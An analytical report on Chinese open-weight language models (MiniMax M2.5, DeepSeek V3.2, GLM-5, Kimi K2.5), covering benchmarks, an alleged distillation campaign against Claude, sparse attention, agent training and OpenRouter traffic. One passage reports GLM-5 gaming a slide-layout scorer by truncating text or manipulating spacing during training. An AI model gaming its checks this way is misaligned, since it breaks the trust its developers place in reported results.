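The first column supports MiniMax's main claim. M2.5 scored 4.4 points lower than in MiniMax's own test, but the scaffold is enough to explain the gap. The maintainers' simple agent gave almost the same result as OpenCode, and Opus 4.6 was level with M2.5 in both.

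The second column is harder to reconcile with the claim. All five models did worse on the new problems, but M2.5's score fell about twice as much as most of the others'. M2.5 ranked 23rd of the 34 models and agents scored on SWE-rebench.

One likely reason is familiarity with the older test. The SWE-bench problems come from only 12 projects, with 231 of the 500 from the web framework Django, and the fixes have been public for years. MiniMax also trained M2.5 on a huge number of GitHub problems in much the same format, which could make it better at this kind of test than at programming in general. This doesn't show that MiniMax trained it on the test itself. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

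Chance may also account for some of the gap, since the 10.7 points between M2.5 and Opus 4.6 amount to about six of the 57 problems. SWE-rebench gives M2.5's score a margin of about 2 points, which is too small to allow for the luck of which problems came up that month. Scores can change a lot from month to month. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January problems and 58.5% on the February ones, although SWE-rebench changed its method in between. But bad luck is a less convincing explanation because MiniMax's next model, M2.7, also scored low on the February problems, at 51.9%, despite beating M2.5 on every programming test in MiniMax's comparison.

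M2.5 was also inconsistent. It solved 63.2% of the SWE-rebench problems at least once in five tries but averaged 54.6% per try, compared with 70.2% and 65.3% for Opus 4.6. OpenHands, a company that makes an open-source programming agent, also saw uneven results when it tried the model before release. OpenHands (2026) ranked M2.5 fourth on its own set of software tests, behind two Claude Opus models and GPT-5.2 Codex, and judged it about as good as Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model. M2.5 was especially good at building new apps, but it once sent its changes to the wrong branch of a project and sometimes failed to mark its answer as instructed. Such slips gave mlabonne, who admired the model, reason to doubt that it was consistent enough for production work. OpenHands wasn't entirely impartial, since it had early access from MiniMax and a promotional offer to announce.

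On a broader range of tasks, M2.5 was typical of the leading open-weight models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 42 on an index that combines many tests, the same score as DeepSeek V3.2 and below Kimi K2.5 (47) and GLM-5 (50). M2.5 was better than M2.1 at office tasks but much more likely to make up answers. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered about 25% of the questions correctly and 66% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions that it didn't get right, up from 67% for M2.1. This is a serious fault in a model that people ask for facts, but it matters less in programming, where an agent can often run the code and discover the mistake.

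### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after M2.5's release, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of secretly using Claude to train their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies got it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

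Distillation means training one model on the output of another. AI companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic described that use as legitimate but objected to competitors distilling Claude, which its terms of service prohibit. Fortune (2026) reported that the accusation raised the question of how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax's requests focused on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic said it traced the requests through technical records, matched their timing with MiniMax's public product plans, and caught the operation while MiniMax was still training the model. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

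Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model. It could have been M2.5, which came out shortly after Opus 4.6, or M2.1, which came out about a month after Opus 4.5's November release. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. It also competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it argued for in the same post. Still, its figures are specific, and it is in a good position to know who was using its service.

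None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report on the accusation. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused the company of distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many experts doubted that distillation could account for K3's abilities. It added that Anthropic had received little public sympathy in February because it had trained its own models on large amounts of copyrighted material.

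If the accusation is true, it could explain some of M2.5's skill as an agent. Reinforcement learning works poorly when a model almost never succeeds, because there are few good attempts to learn from. Examples of Claude completing similar tasks would give the model a much better start. Thirteen million exchanges would be plenty. At 50 exchanges per task, they would cover 260,000 tasks, more than the 200,000 environments in MiniMax's announcement. Anthropic also notes that a company can use such requests to generate new tasks for reinforcement learning.

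Claude's answers could not have supplied much of M2.5's general knowledge. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, 13 million of them would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text in the M2 models' initial training. They also would not explain why M2.5 is cheap to run, which depends on its small number of active parameters.

The test results don't settle the question of distillation. M2.5 was strongest in programming with tools. Anthropic said MiniMax had targeted those skills, but MiniMax's own training environments also concentrated on them. MiniMax acknowledges some distillation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes examples of web research, office work, financial analysis and slide design that came from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which it doesn't name. For the programming data, it describes GitHub projects, automated tests and expert-written instructions, and doesn't mention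 teacher models.

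## How do Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 work?

Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are mixture-of-experts models like M2.5, but each has roughly three to five times as many parameters and uses three to four times as many for each token. DeepSeek developed a way to process long prompts with less computation, and Zhipu adopted it for GLM-5. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to read images and to divide a task among many copies of itself. GLM-5 scored higher than the other two in independent tests of programming and office work, though its lead in programming was small.

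| | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 744 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 40 billion | 32 billion |
| Maximum context (tokens) | 128,000 | about 200,000 | about 256,000 |
| Input | Text | Text | Text, images and video |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | Modified MIT |

The context is all the text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. The MIT licence lets anyone run, change or sell the model with almost no conditions. Moonshot's version also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

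A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K2.5 needs about 64 billion operations per token, V3.2 needs 74 billion and GLM-5 needs 80 billion, compared with 20 billion for M2.5. These figures leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which DeepSeek set out to reduce.

### Sparse attention in DeepSeek V3.2

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. DeepSeek gave three reasons why open-weight models had fallen behind closed ones on complex tasks: this inefficiency, too little reinforcement learning, and weak training for agents.

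DeepSeek's solution, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, adds a small component called the lightning indexer:

1. The indexer gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention reads only those tokens and ignores the rest.

The selection starts again for each new token, so a token that the model ignores at one point can still matter later. The score of an earlier token *s* for the current token *t* is:

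*I*ₜₛ = Σ *w*ₜⱼ × ReLU(*q*ₜⱼ · *k*ₛ)

The sum covers the indexer's heads, which score in parallel. Head *j* computes a list of numbers, *q*ₜⱼ, from the current token and takes its dot product with *k*ₛ, a list computed from the earlier token. The dot product is high when the two lists match well. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and *w*ₜⱼ is the head's weight, which also depends on the current token.

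Suppose there are two heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An earlier token that matches them at 2 and −1 gets a score of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, because the negative match counts as 0. Another token that matches them at 0.5 and 3 gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25. If the model could keep only one, it would keep the first.

For the last token of a 128,000-token text, ordinary attention reads 128,000 tokens and sparse attention reads 2,048, about 62 times fewer. Tokens near the beginning save less, and the first 2,048 save nothing, because they have no more than 2,048 tokens to read. The totals for the whole text are:

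- Ordinary attention: 128,000 × 128,001 / 2, or about 8.19 billion pairs of tokens
- Sparse attention: 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 + 125,952 × 2,048, or about 0.26 billion pairs

The main attention therefore compares about 31 times fewer pairs of tokens. Its computation falls from O(*L*²) to O(*Lk*), where *L* is the length of the text and *k* is the number of tokens kept. Doubling a text from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens quadruples the computation for ordinary attention but only about doubles it for sparse attention.

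The real saving is much smaller than 31 times. The indexer still has to score all 8.19 billion pairs, although each score takes little computation because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers. In its GLM-5 technical report, Zhipu estimates that the method cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. It doesn't reduce the computation in the experts. The host also has to keep the stored data for every earlier token in memory, since the indexer might select any of them among the next 2,048.

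DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the full attention would concentrate on. DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to attending to only part of the text.

The change seems to have reduced quality little, if at all. DeepSeek released an experimental version in September 2025, and outside testers compared it with V3.1-Terminus. The experimental version scored four points higher on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning about long documents, and also did better on a test about long stories. Users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, rated the two models about equally. DeepSeek chose which outside results to cite, but they cover quite different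 uses.

V3.2 depends heavily on the indexer choosing well. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests reduced versions of the indexer on three sets of long-text tasks. At settings of 1/4 and 1/8, the differences from the original were within the margin of error. At 1/32, the score on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, fell by 29.8 points.

### Training DeepSeek V3.2 as an agent

DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. It trained a specialist model for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their answers as training examples for V3.2. A final round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation together, because a model that is trained on one skill after another tends to lose the earlier ones.

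The agent training included about 85,000 tasks. About 50,000 involved searching the web, about 25,000 involved repairing real software, and about 5,900 required the model to run code to solve a problem. The remaining 4,417 were set in 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own data and tools. An agent wrote these environments, their tasks and the programs that check the answers.

One invented task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The second day's spending limits depend on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a valid plan means searching through many combinations, but a program can easily check a finished plan. This makes such tasks useful for reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable score for every attempt.

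DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on invented tasks alone, to test whether the gains would carry over to other work. The model's scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use that were not part of the training. Reinforcement learning limited to search and programming did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that an agent needs varied training as well as a lot of it.

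V3.2 keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next and discards it when the user sends a new message. Some agents, such as Roo Code, send tool results to the model as user messages. This makes V3.2 discard its reasoning after every step, so DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off with those agents.

DeepSeek also found that V3.2 often checks its work repeatedly, which can fill its 128,000-token context before the task is finished. The company acknowledged that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and needs more tokens to match the quality of their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, V3.2 averaged 21,000 output tokens per question, against 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher. Using more tokens per answer makes a model look more popular in a ranking by tokens.

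A variant called V3.2-Speciale could reason for longer and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42. It used even more tokens, 35,000 per question on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek trained the standard V3.2 with a stricter token limit to make it cheaper and faster.

### GLM-5 and sparse attention

Zhipu confirms that GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The company pretrained the model on about 28.5 trillion tokens and added the sparse attention indexer near the end, in the same two stages as DeepSeek. The second stage used 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek's.

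Sparse attention seems to handle long texts about as well as ordinary attention. On four tests with 128,000 tokens of text, the sparse version tied once, did better twice and did worse on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several documents. Its score there was 63.0, compared with 66.3 for ordinary attention.

Zhipu also used a 9-billion-parameter model to test alternatives that need less computation. When every other layer was limited to a window of recent text, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 75.3 to 44.9 at 128,000 tokens. Choosing more carefully which layers had a window reduced the loss to 5.7 points. MiniMax had run into a similar problem with windows. Sparse attention, tested on another small model, lowered the score by only 0.35 points at the same length.

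The model can't use a token that the indexer leaves out, and the HotpotQA result shows that the method can lose information. Zhipu's description of it as "lossless by construction" is therefore too strong, but its measurements do support using the method over the alternatives.

Sparse attention also caused a problem in reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's attempts and another calculates how to change its parameters, and both need to select the same 2,048 tokens. Zhipu found that a fast routine for picking the highest-scoring tokens did not always select the same ones. With that routine, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. Zhipu switched to a slightly slower but consistent routine and kept the indexer fixed during reinforcement learning.

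### How GLM-5 trained on long tasks

Like MiniMax with Forge, Zhipu had to avoid leaving chips idle while training waited for the slowest attempts. It made generation and training asynchronous, so neither has to wait for the other.

In GLM-5's agent training, one group of chips runs agents continuously. When the agents have completed a set number of attempts at their tasks, a second group of chips uses those attempts to update the model. It sends the new parameters to the first group after every few updates, while the agents keep working. Zhipu could run more than 1,000 attempts at once.

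The drawback is that a long attempt may begin with one version of the model and end with another. Zhipu handles this by recording the probability of each token when the model generates it. During training, it calculates:

*rₜ* = *π*(*oₜ*) / *π*ᵣₒₗₗₒᵤₜ(*oₜ*)

*rₜ* is the token's probability under the current model divided by its recorded probability. If *rₜ* is close enough to 1, Zhipu includes the token in the update, weighted by *rₜ*. Otherwise, Zhipu leaves the token out.

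MiniMax's CISPO keeps tokens whose probability has risen sharply but limits their weight. Zhipu drops such tokens to prevent large mismatches from making training unstable. Moonshot used a similar cut-off for Kimi K2.5. The companies did not test these rules against each other on the same model, so it's hard to say which is better.

Zhipu also discards an attempt if it started too many model versions ago. With a limit of five versions, for example, it would discard an attempt that began with version 12 once training had reached version 20. It excludes attempts that failed because the test environment crashed, too, since those failures don't reflect the model's ability.

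The training tasks included over 10,000 software problems in nine programming languages, thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions based on more than two million web pages. For mathematics and science, Zhipu favoured problems that GLM-4.7 rarely solved but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. Using American models to choose problems is different from training on their answers. Anthropic did not include Zhipu in its February accusation of distillation.

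When Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, a program scored whether the content fitted on the page. The model sometimes got a high score by cutting off long text or manipulating the spacing instead of laying out the slides properly. Zhipu changed the program that displays the slides to prevent this, and the share of pages with the correct proportions eventually rose from 40% to 92%.

### The chips that run GLM-5

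Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on chips from seven Chinese companies: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. In its main example, Zhipu fit the model into the memory of a single Huawei Atlas 800T A3 machine by storing the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers and most of the others as 8-bit numbers. If all 744 billion parameters were stored at 4 bits, they would take up about 372 gigabytes, half as much as at 8 bits.

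Zhipu says one Chinese machine ran GLM-5 about as well as a foreign cluster with two graphics chips (GPUs) and halved the cost of processing long texts. It doesn't name the foreign hardware or give speeds, so this is weak evidence that Chinese chips had caught up. The result does show that a company with no access to Nvidia's best chips could host the model.

Developers on OpenRouter did not need Chinese chips to use GLM-5. Zhipu's launch partners included Amazon, Google Cloud and the American hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks. Kimi K2.5 also runs on common American chips. Nvidia lists its H100 and H200 as supported, and Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia's H800.

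GLM-5 also has a small extra part that speeds it up on any chip by predicting several tokens ahead for the full model to check all at once. In Zhipu's test, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 accepted tokens per round, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has a similar feature.

### The anonymous trial of GLM-5

OpenRouter's listing for Pony Alpha, the anonymous version of GLM-5, recommended it for programming, agents, reasoning and role-play, as quoted in *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026). The programming agent company Kilo also offered it to its users and warned them that the provider was logging prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model.

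Zhipu later called the feedback "pure and unbiased" because people did not know whose model they were using. By its preliminary count, 45% of users correctly guessed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, while 25% guessed Anthropic's next Claude Sonnet, 20% DeepSeek and 10% xAI's Grok. *Identifying Pony Alpha*, dated 8 February, already treats GLM-5 as a likely candidate, because people online expected it that month and OpenAI and Anthropic had just released new models.

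The trial was therefore only partly blind. It was also free, so it couldn't show how many developers would have chosen GLM-5 at its normal price. But it gave Zhipu several days of real requests from programmers outside China, and gave those programmers a reason to watch for the launch.

### Training Kimi K2.5 on text and images

Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by taking Kimi K2, a text-only model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. A vision encoder divides each picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A second component converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside text. For video, the encoder processes up to four frames together and averages them, so a video takes up about a quarter of the context it otherwise would.

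Developers often add images late in training and in large amounts. Moonshot compared that approach with adding fewer images from the start, keeping the total number of text and image tokens the same:

| When images were added | Share of images after that | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
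| After 50% of training | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

Adding images early gave the best result in every column. When they were added late, the model's ability with text dropped temporarily. Moonshot could not fully use the best approach for K2.5 because Kimi K2 had already finished nearly all of its text-only training. The experiment supports mixing images in steadily from that point on, which is what Moonshot did.

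Moonshot next used text-only examples to teach the model to work with images. In these examples, the model writes Python code to crop or measure a picture, for instance. Moonshot found that examples with real images gave much worse results, possibly because it had too few good examples of that kind. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks that the model couldn't solve without looking at the image, such as counting objects or reading charts.

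After the training on visual tasks, K2.5 also improved on tests with no images. Its score rose from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2. Moonshot concluded that training on images improves reasoning about text. That may be true, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that extra training of any kind would have helped.

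A programmer can give K2.5 a picture of the desired result to work from. Moonshot AI showed it rebuilding a website from a video, and checking how its own web page looked and correcting it. With GLM-5 or V3.2, the user would have to describe the page in words or add another model that accepts images.

### The agent swarm

Moonshot also trained K2.5 to lead a group of agents, which it calls an agent swarm. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, divides the task and creates up to 100 sub-agents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Willison interpreted the claim as meaning that K2.5 is better at handling long series of tool calls and was trained to split work among several agents.

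Moonshot AI's technical report describes the orchestrator's two special tools. The first creates a sub-agent with a name and instructions. The second gives a sub-agent a task, and the orchestrator can use it many times at once. Each sub-agent searches, reads and reasons separately, then returns a single message. In one demonstration, sub-agents went through 24 hours of video game footage in 32 videos, and the orchestrator combined their findings into an illustrated web page.

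During training, Moonshot changed only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. If both had been learning, it would have been hard to tell which deserved credit for a good answer, because a swarm can succeed despite a bad sub-agent or fail despite several good ones. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = *λ₁* × parallel + *λ₂* × finish + performance

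The performance part measures whether the swarm completed the task well. The parallel part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Moonshot found that without this reward, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself and never learns whether dividing the work would be better. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the finish part rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete.

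Moonshot gradually reduced *λ₁* and *λ₂* to zero. By the end of training, the reward depended only on the result, so creating sub-agents raised the reward only when they helped.

Moonshot also limited the time a task could take, which it measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (*S*ₘₐᵢₙ + max *S*ₛᵤᵦ)

The sum covers the stages of the task. *S*ₘₐᵢₙ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max *S*ₛᵤᵦ is the number the slowest sub-agent takes in that stage.

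If a task involves researching 20 companies, with ten steps for each, a single agent needs 200 steps. An orchestrator could use one step to assign the companies to 20 sub-agents, wait ten steps for them and use one more to write the answer, which makes 12 critical steps. If one company needs 30 steps, the total rises to 32, even though the other 19 sub-agents finish after ten. To lower that total, the orchestrator has to split the work on the slow company, because adding sub-agents for the others wouldn't help.

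### How much faster and better was the swarm?

Moonshot AI measured the swarm's speed on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web. The swarm reached the same quality as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the advantage grew as the required quality rose. Moonshot AI also announced that running time fell by 80% on its internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup. The two figures probably come from different tests, and the WideSearch figure is documented in more detail.

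The answers improved too. The score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 on WideSearch, from 41.6 to 58.3 on Moonshot's own swarm test, and from 60.6 to 78.4 on BrowseComp. But a single K2.5 agent achieved much of the BrowseComp gain by deleting its history whenever its context filled up. It scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

A swarm finishes sooner but doesn't necessarily do less work. In the 20-company example, the swarm takes 12 critical steps and 202 steps in total. Moonshot's limit applies to the critical steps, so training teaches the orchestrator to save time but does little to reduce its token use.

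Sub-agents can also duplicate each other's work. The ten-call task from the first section starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 after each step, for a total of 190,000 prompt tokens. Five sub-agents could in theory do two steps each. But if each reads the same 10,000 tokens and spends two extra steps finding information the others already have, each processes 52,000 prompt tokens. Together they process 260,000, not counting the orchestrator's.

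For long tasks, a swarm can use fewer tokens than one agent making the same number of calls, because each sub-agent resends only its own short history. Its bigger effect is probably to make much larger tasks practical. With the same starting size and growth as before, 100 sub-agents making 15 calls each process 36 million prompt tokens, about 190 times as many as the ten-call task. A single agent making 1,500 calls would pass K2.5's context limit after just over 120 and have to start deleting its history.

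Swarms probably don't account for much of K2.5's use on OpenRouter in February. At launch, Moonshot offered Agent Swarm as a trial feature on its own website, where the tokens don't pass through OpenRouter. A developer could have built a similar system with the two tools Moonshot published, but that would have taken some work. Moonshot reported times and steps for the swarm but no token totals, so the size of their effect on token use is a guess.

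Even without a swarm, K2.5 uses a lot of tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, it averaged 14,000 output tokens per question, twice as many as V3.2. Moonshot had tried to reduce its output with a method called Toggle, which alternates between rewarding short correct answers and letting the model reason at length. On the earlier K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of quality.

### Test results for the three models

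Most of these results come from the developers, who used Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison. The last row is from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 73.1 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus agent (%) | 39.3 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 59.3 |
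| BrowseComp, history kept (%) | 51.4 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 37.0 |
| BrowseComp, old history deleted (%) | 67.6 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 57.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (%) | 25.1 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance) | $1,034 | $4,432 | $1,198 | $4,967 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | 1,195 | 1,409 | 1,288 | 1,400 |

The three companies used different set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek and Moonshot each used their own agent, while Zhipu used OpenHands with instructions tailored to GLM-5. Moonshot also averaged five runs and switched off K2.5's reasoning for this test, because the model scored higher without it. When SWE-bench's maintainers ran all three models with the same simple agent, the gap between GLM-5 and V3.2 shrank from 4.7 points to 2.

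V3.2 and K2.5 ran without reasoning in the Terminal-Bench row because their systems for keeping reasoning between steps don't work with the Terminus agent, so the row understates both models. In Claude Code, with reasoning on, V3.2 scored 46.4, still about ten points below GLM-5.

In its main table, Zhipu lists GLM-5's BrowseComp score without history management as 62.0. Elsewhere in the same report, Zhipu writes that GLM-5 scored 55.3 until the agent began removing old search results, which raised the score to 62.0. The fair comparison with Kimi K2.5's 60.6 is therefore 55.3, so K2.5 is better than GLM-5 at searching with its history intact.

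GLM-5's clearest lead over K2.5 and V3.2 is on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, GLM-5 ended with about four times as much money as either of them. It still fell short of Opus 4.5 on parts of Zhipu's own programming tests. When building web pages, GLM-5 met 71% to 77% of the individual requirements, about the same as Opus except on the simplest type of page. But it met every requirement on only 33% to 39% of pages, compared with 40% to 52% for Opus. On a series of connected changes to one project, where an early mistake can break later work, GLM-5 scored 52.3 and Opus scored 61.6.

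GDPval-AA is a better guide to how the models rank overall, because Artificial Analysis ran it on all of them. It tests models on professional tasks such as writing reports and rates them the way chess players are rated. On the usual chess scale, GLM-5's lead of 121 points over K2.5 means it should win about two in three comparisons between them. It should beat V3.2 about 77% of the time and Opus 4.5 about half the time.

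GLM-5's progress in programming looks smaller on SWE-rebench. It solved 42.1% of the January 2026 problems, while its predecessor, GLM-4.7, solved 41.3%. The difference is within the margin of error, even though GLM-5 has about twice as many parameters. Zhipu reasonably presents the result as evidence that GLM-5 can handle new problems.

GLM-5 is much better than GLM-4.7 at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Hugging Face reports that it scored −1 on Artificial Analysis's index of factual reliability, 35 points higher than GLM-4.7. The index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. On that scale, M2.5 would score about −41.

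### Which work suits each model

The three models have a lot in common because their developers borrow from each other's published work, especially DeepSeek's. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention and a version of its reinforcement learning method. All three use the compressed form of attention data that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, which saves memory on long texts. Moonshot and Zhipu also tested their models on BrowseComp with DeepSeek's technique of deleting the history when it gets too long.

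All three developers also trained their models to use tools over many steps, so any of them can run a programming agent. GLM-5 has the best evidence for tasks that take hours or involve many connected changes. Kimi K2.5 is the obvious choice when the input includes screenshots, designs or video, and it also did well at web research. V3.2 is better suited to shorter text tasks, because it has the smallest context window of the three and tends to fill it with repeated checks. However, it scored close to the other two when the SWE-bench maintainers ran their benchmark, and it usually needed fewer tokens than K2.5 to answer a question.

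## What software was sending the tokens?

Agents sent much of OpenRouter's traffic in February, and programming was the main use. American customers probably sent a large share of the tokens that Chinese models processed. The largest named source of tokens on the platform was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, which grew from about 1% of the total in late January to about 13% by mid-February. OpenRouter's February rankings give totals for each app and each model but don't show which apps used which models, so OpenClaw could account for nearly all of the Chinese lead or very little of it.

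### How an agent multiplies tokens

An agent resends the history of its task with every call to the model, so the same text counts as input many times. Suppose the first prompt has *c* tokens and each step adds *g* more, made up of the model's answer and the result of any tool it used. The prompt at step *k* then has *c* + (*k* − 1)*g* tokens, and over *n* steps:

total input = *nc* + *g*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

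The *nc* part is the original instructions and files, sent *n* times. The rest is the accumulated history, which grows with the square of the number of steps. For the task in the first section, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, the totals are:

| Steps | Last prompt (tokens) | Total input (tokens) | Total input ÷ length of the finished record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 6 |
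| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 | 12 |
| 40 | 88,000 | 1,960,000 | 22 |
| 80 | 168,000 | 7,120,000 | 42 |

Doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 triples the input, and doubling the number from 40 to 80 multiplies the input by 3.6. Prompt caching, which lets a host reuse its computation for text it has already received, makes the repeated input cheaper, but the repeated tokens are still counted.

MiniMax reports that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, slightly fewer than the 3.72 million for M2.1. An agent with the starting size and growth in the table would use 3.52 million tokens in 55 steps. MiniMax didn't publish the number of steps, so other combinations of starting size, growth and steps are possible. But the average task took 22.8 minutes, so 55 steps would mean one every 25 seconds, which is realistic for an agent that edits files and runs tests.

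Nearly all of those tokens must have been input. MiniMax advertises a speed of 100 tokens per second for the faster version of M2.5, so the model could generate at most about 137,000 tokens in 22.8 minutes, or 4% of the total.

If each task used 3.52 million tokens, M2.5's 2.83 trillion tokens in the 22 February ranking would equal about 804,000 tasks. This is only a rough guide, because real use included both short questions and much longer jobs. If a developer's agent handled 20 such tasks on each of five working days, about 8,000 developers could have produced M2.5's entire total and put it in first place. That is less than 0.2% of the developers on OpenRouter, whom Aubakirova and colleagues numbered at more than five million in December 2025.

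People who type their own questions can't generate this much traffic. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a programming agent can make thousands of requests.

### The growth of programming

Aubakirova and colleagues studied over 100 trillion tokens and found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. They couldn't read the prompts, so they relied on labels that OpenRouter generates automatically. OpenRouter randomly samples about 0.25% of prompts and answers, from users who agree to this in return for a discount. A Google text classifier then assigns a subject based on at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt.

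An agent's prompt usually begins with standing instructions, so those 1,000 characters may reflect the agent more than the task. A request for a programming agent to draft an email would probably still count as programming. Consistent labels also began only in May 2025, so the 11% may reflect late spring more than January. These problems make the exact shares doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

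Requests also got longer, which could be measured without a classifier. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average answer grew from 150 to 400. Programming prompts often had more than 20,000 tokens, while other kinds stayed much shorter. By late 2025, an average request and its answer used about 5,400 tokens together, so one of MiniMax's SWE-bench tasks used as many tokens as 650 average requests.

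For most of the study period, Anthropic received over 60% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on programming. Its share first fell below 60% in the week of 17 November, while MiniMax was gaining. Customers who used open-weight models for programming switched models readily. Chinese models handled most of that work in mid-2025 but lost their majority within months to open-weight models from other countries. A good new programming model could therefore quickly gain users who were already used to open-weight models.

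The trend towards agents continued after the study ended. Gülen reported in February that agents generated more than half of all output tokens on the platform. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026), agents' token use grew fourteenfold between February and August, when they used nearly five times as many tokens as human users.

### The largest apps in February

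On 22 February, OpenRouter displayed a ranking of apps below its ranking of models. These were the ten largest:

| App | What it does | Tokens (billions) | Approximate share of an average day (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Personal agent | 291 | 17 |
| Kilo Code | Programming agent | 142 | 8 |
| BLACKBOXAI | Programming agent | 58.7 | 3 |
| Cline | Programming agent | 52.4 | 3 |
| liteLLM | Passes on other software's requests | 33.5 | 2 |
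| Janitor AI | Character chat | 28.2 | 2 |
| Descript | Audio and video editing | 25.1 | 1 |
| ISEKAI ZERO | Character adventures | 24.6 | 1 |
| Claude Code | Programming agent | 18.7 | 1 |
| Roo Code | Programming agents | 12.8 | 1 |

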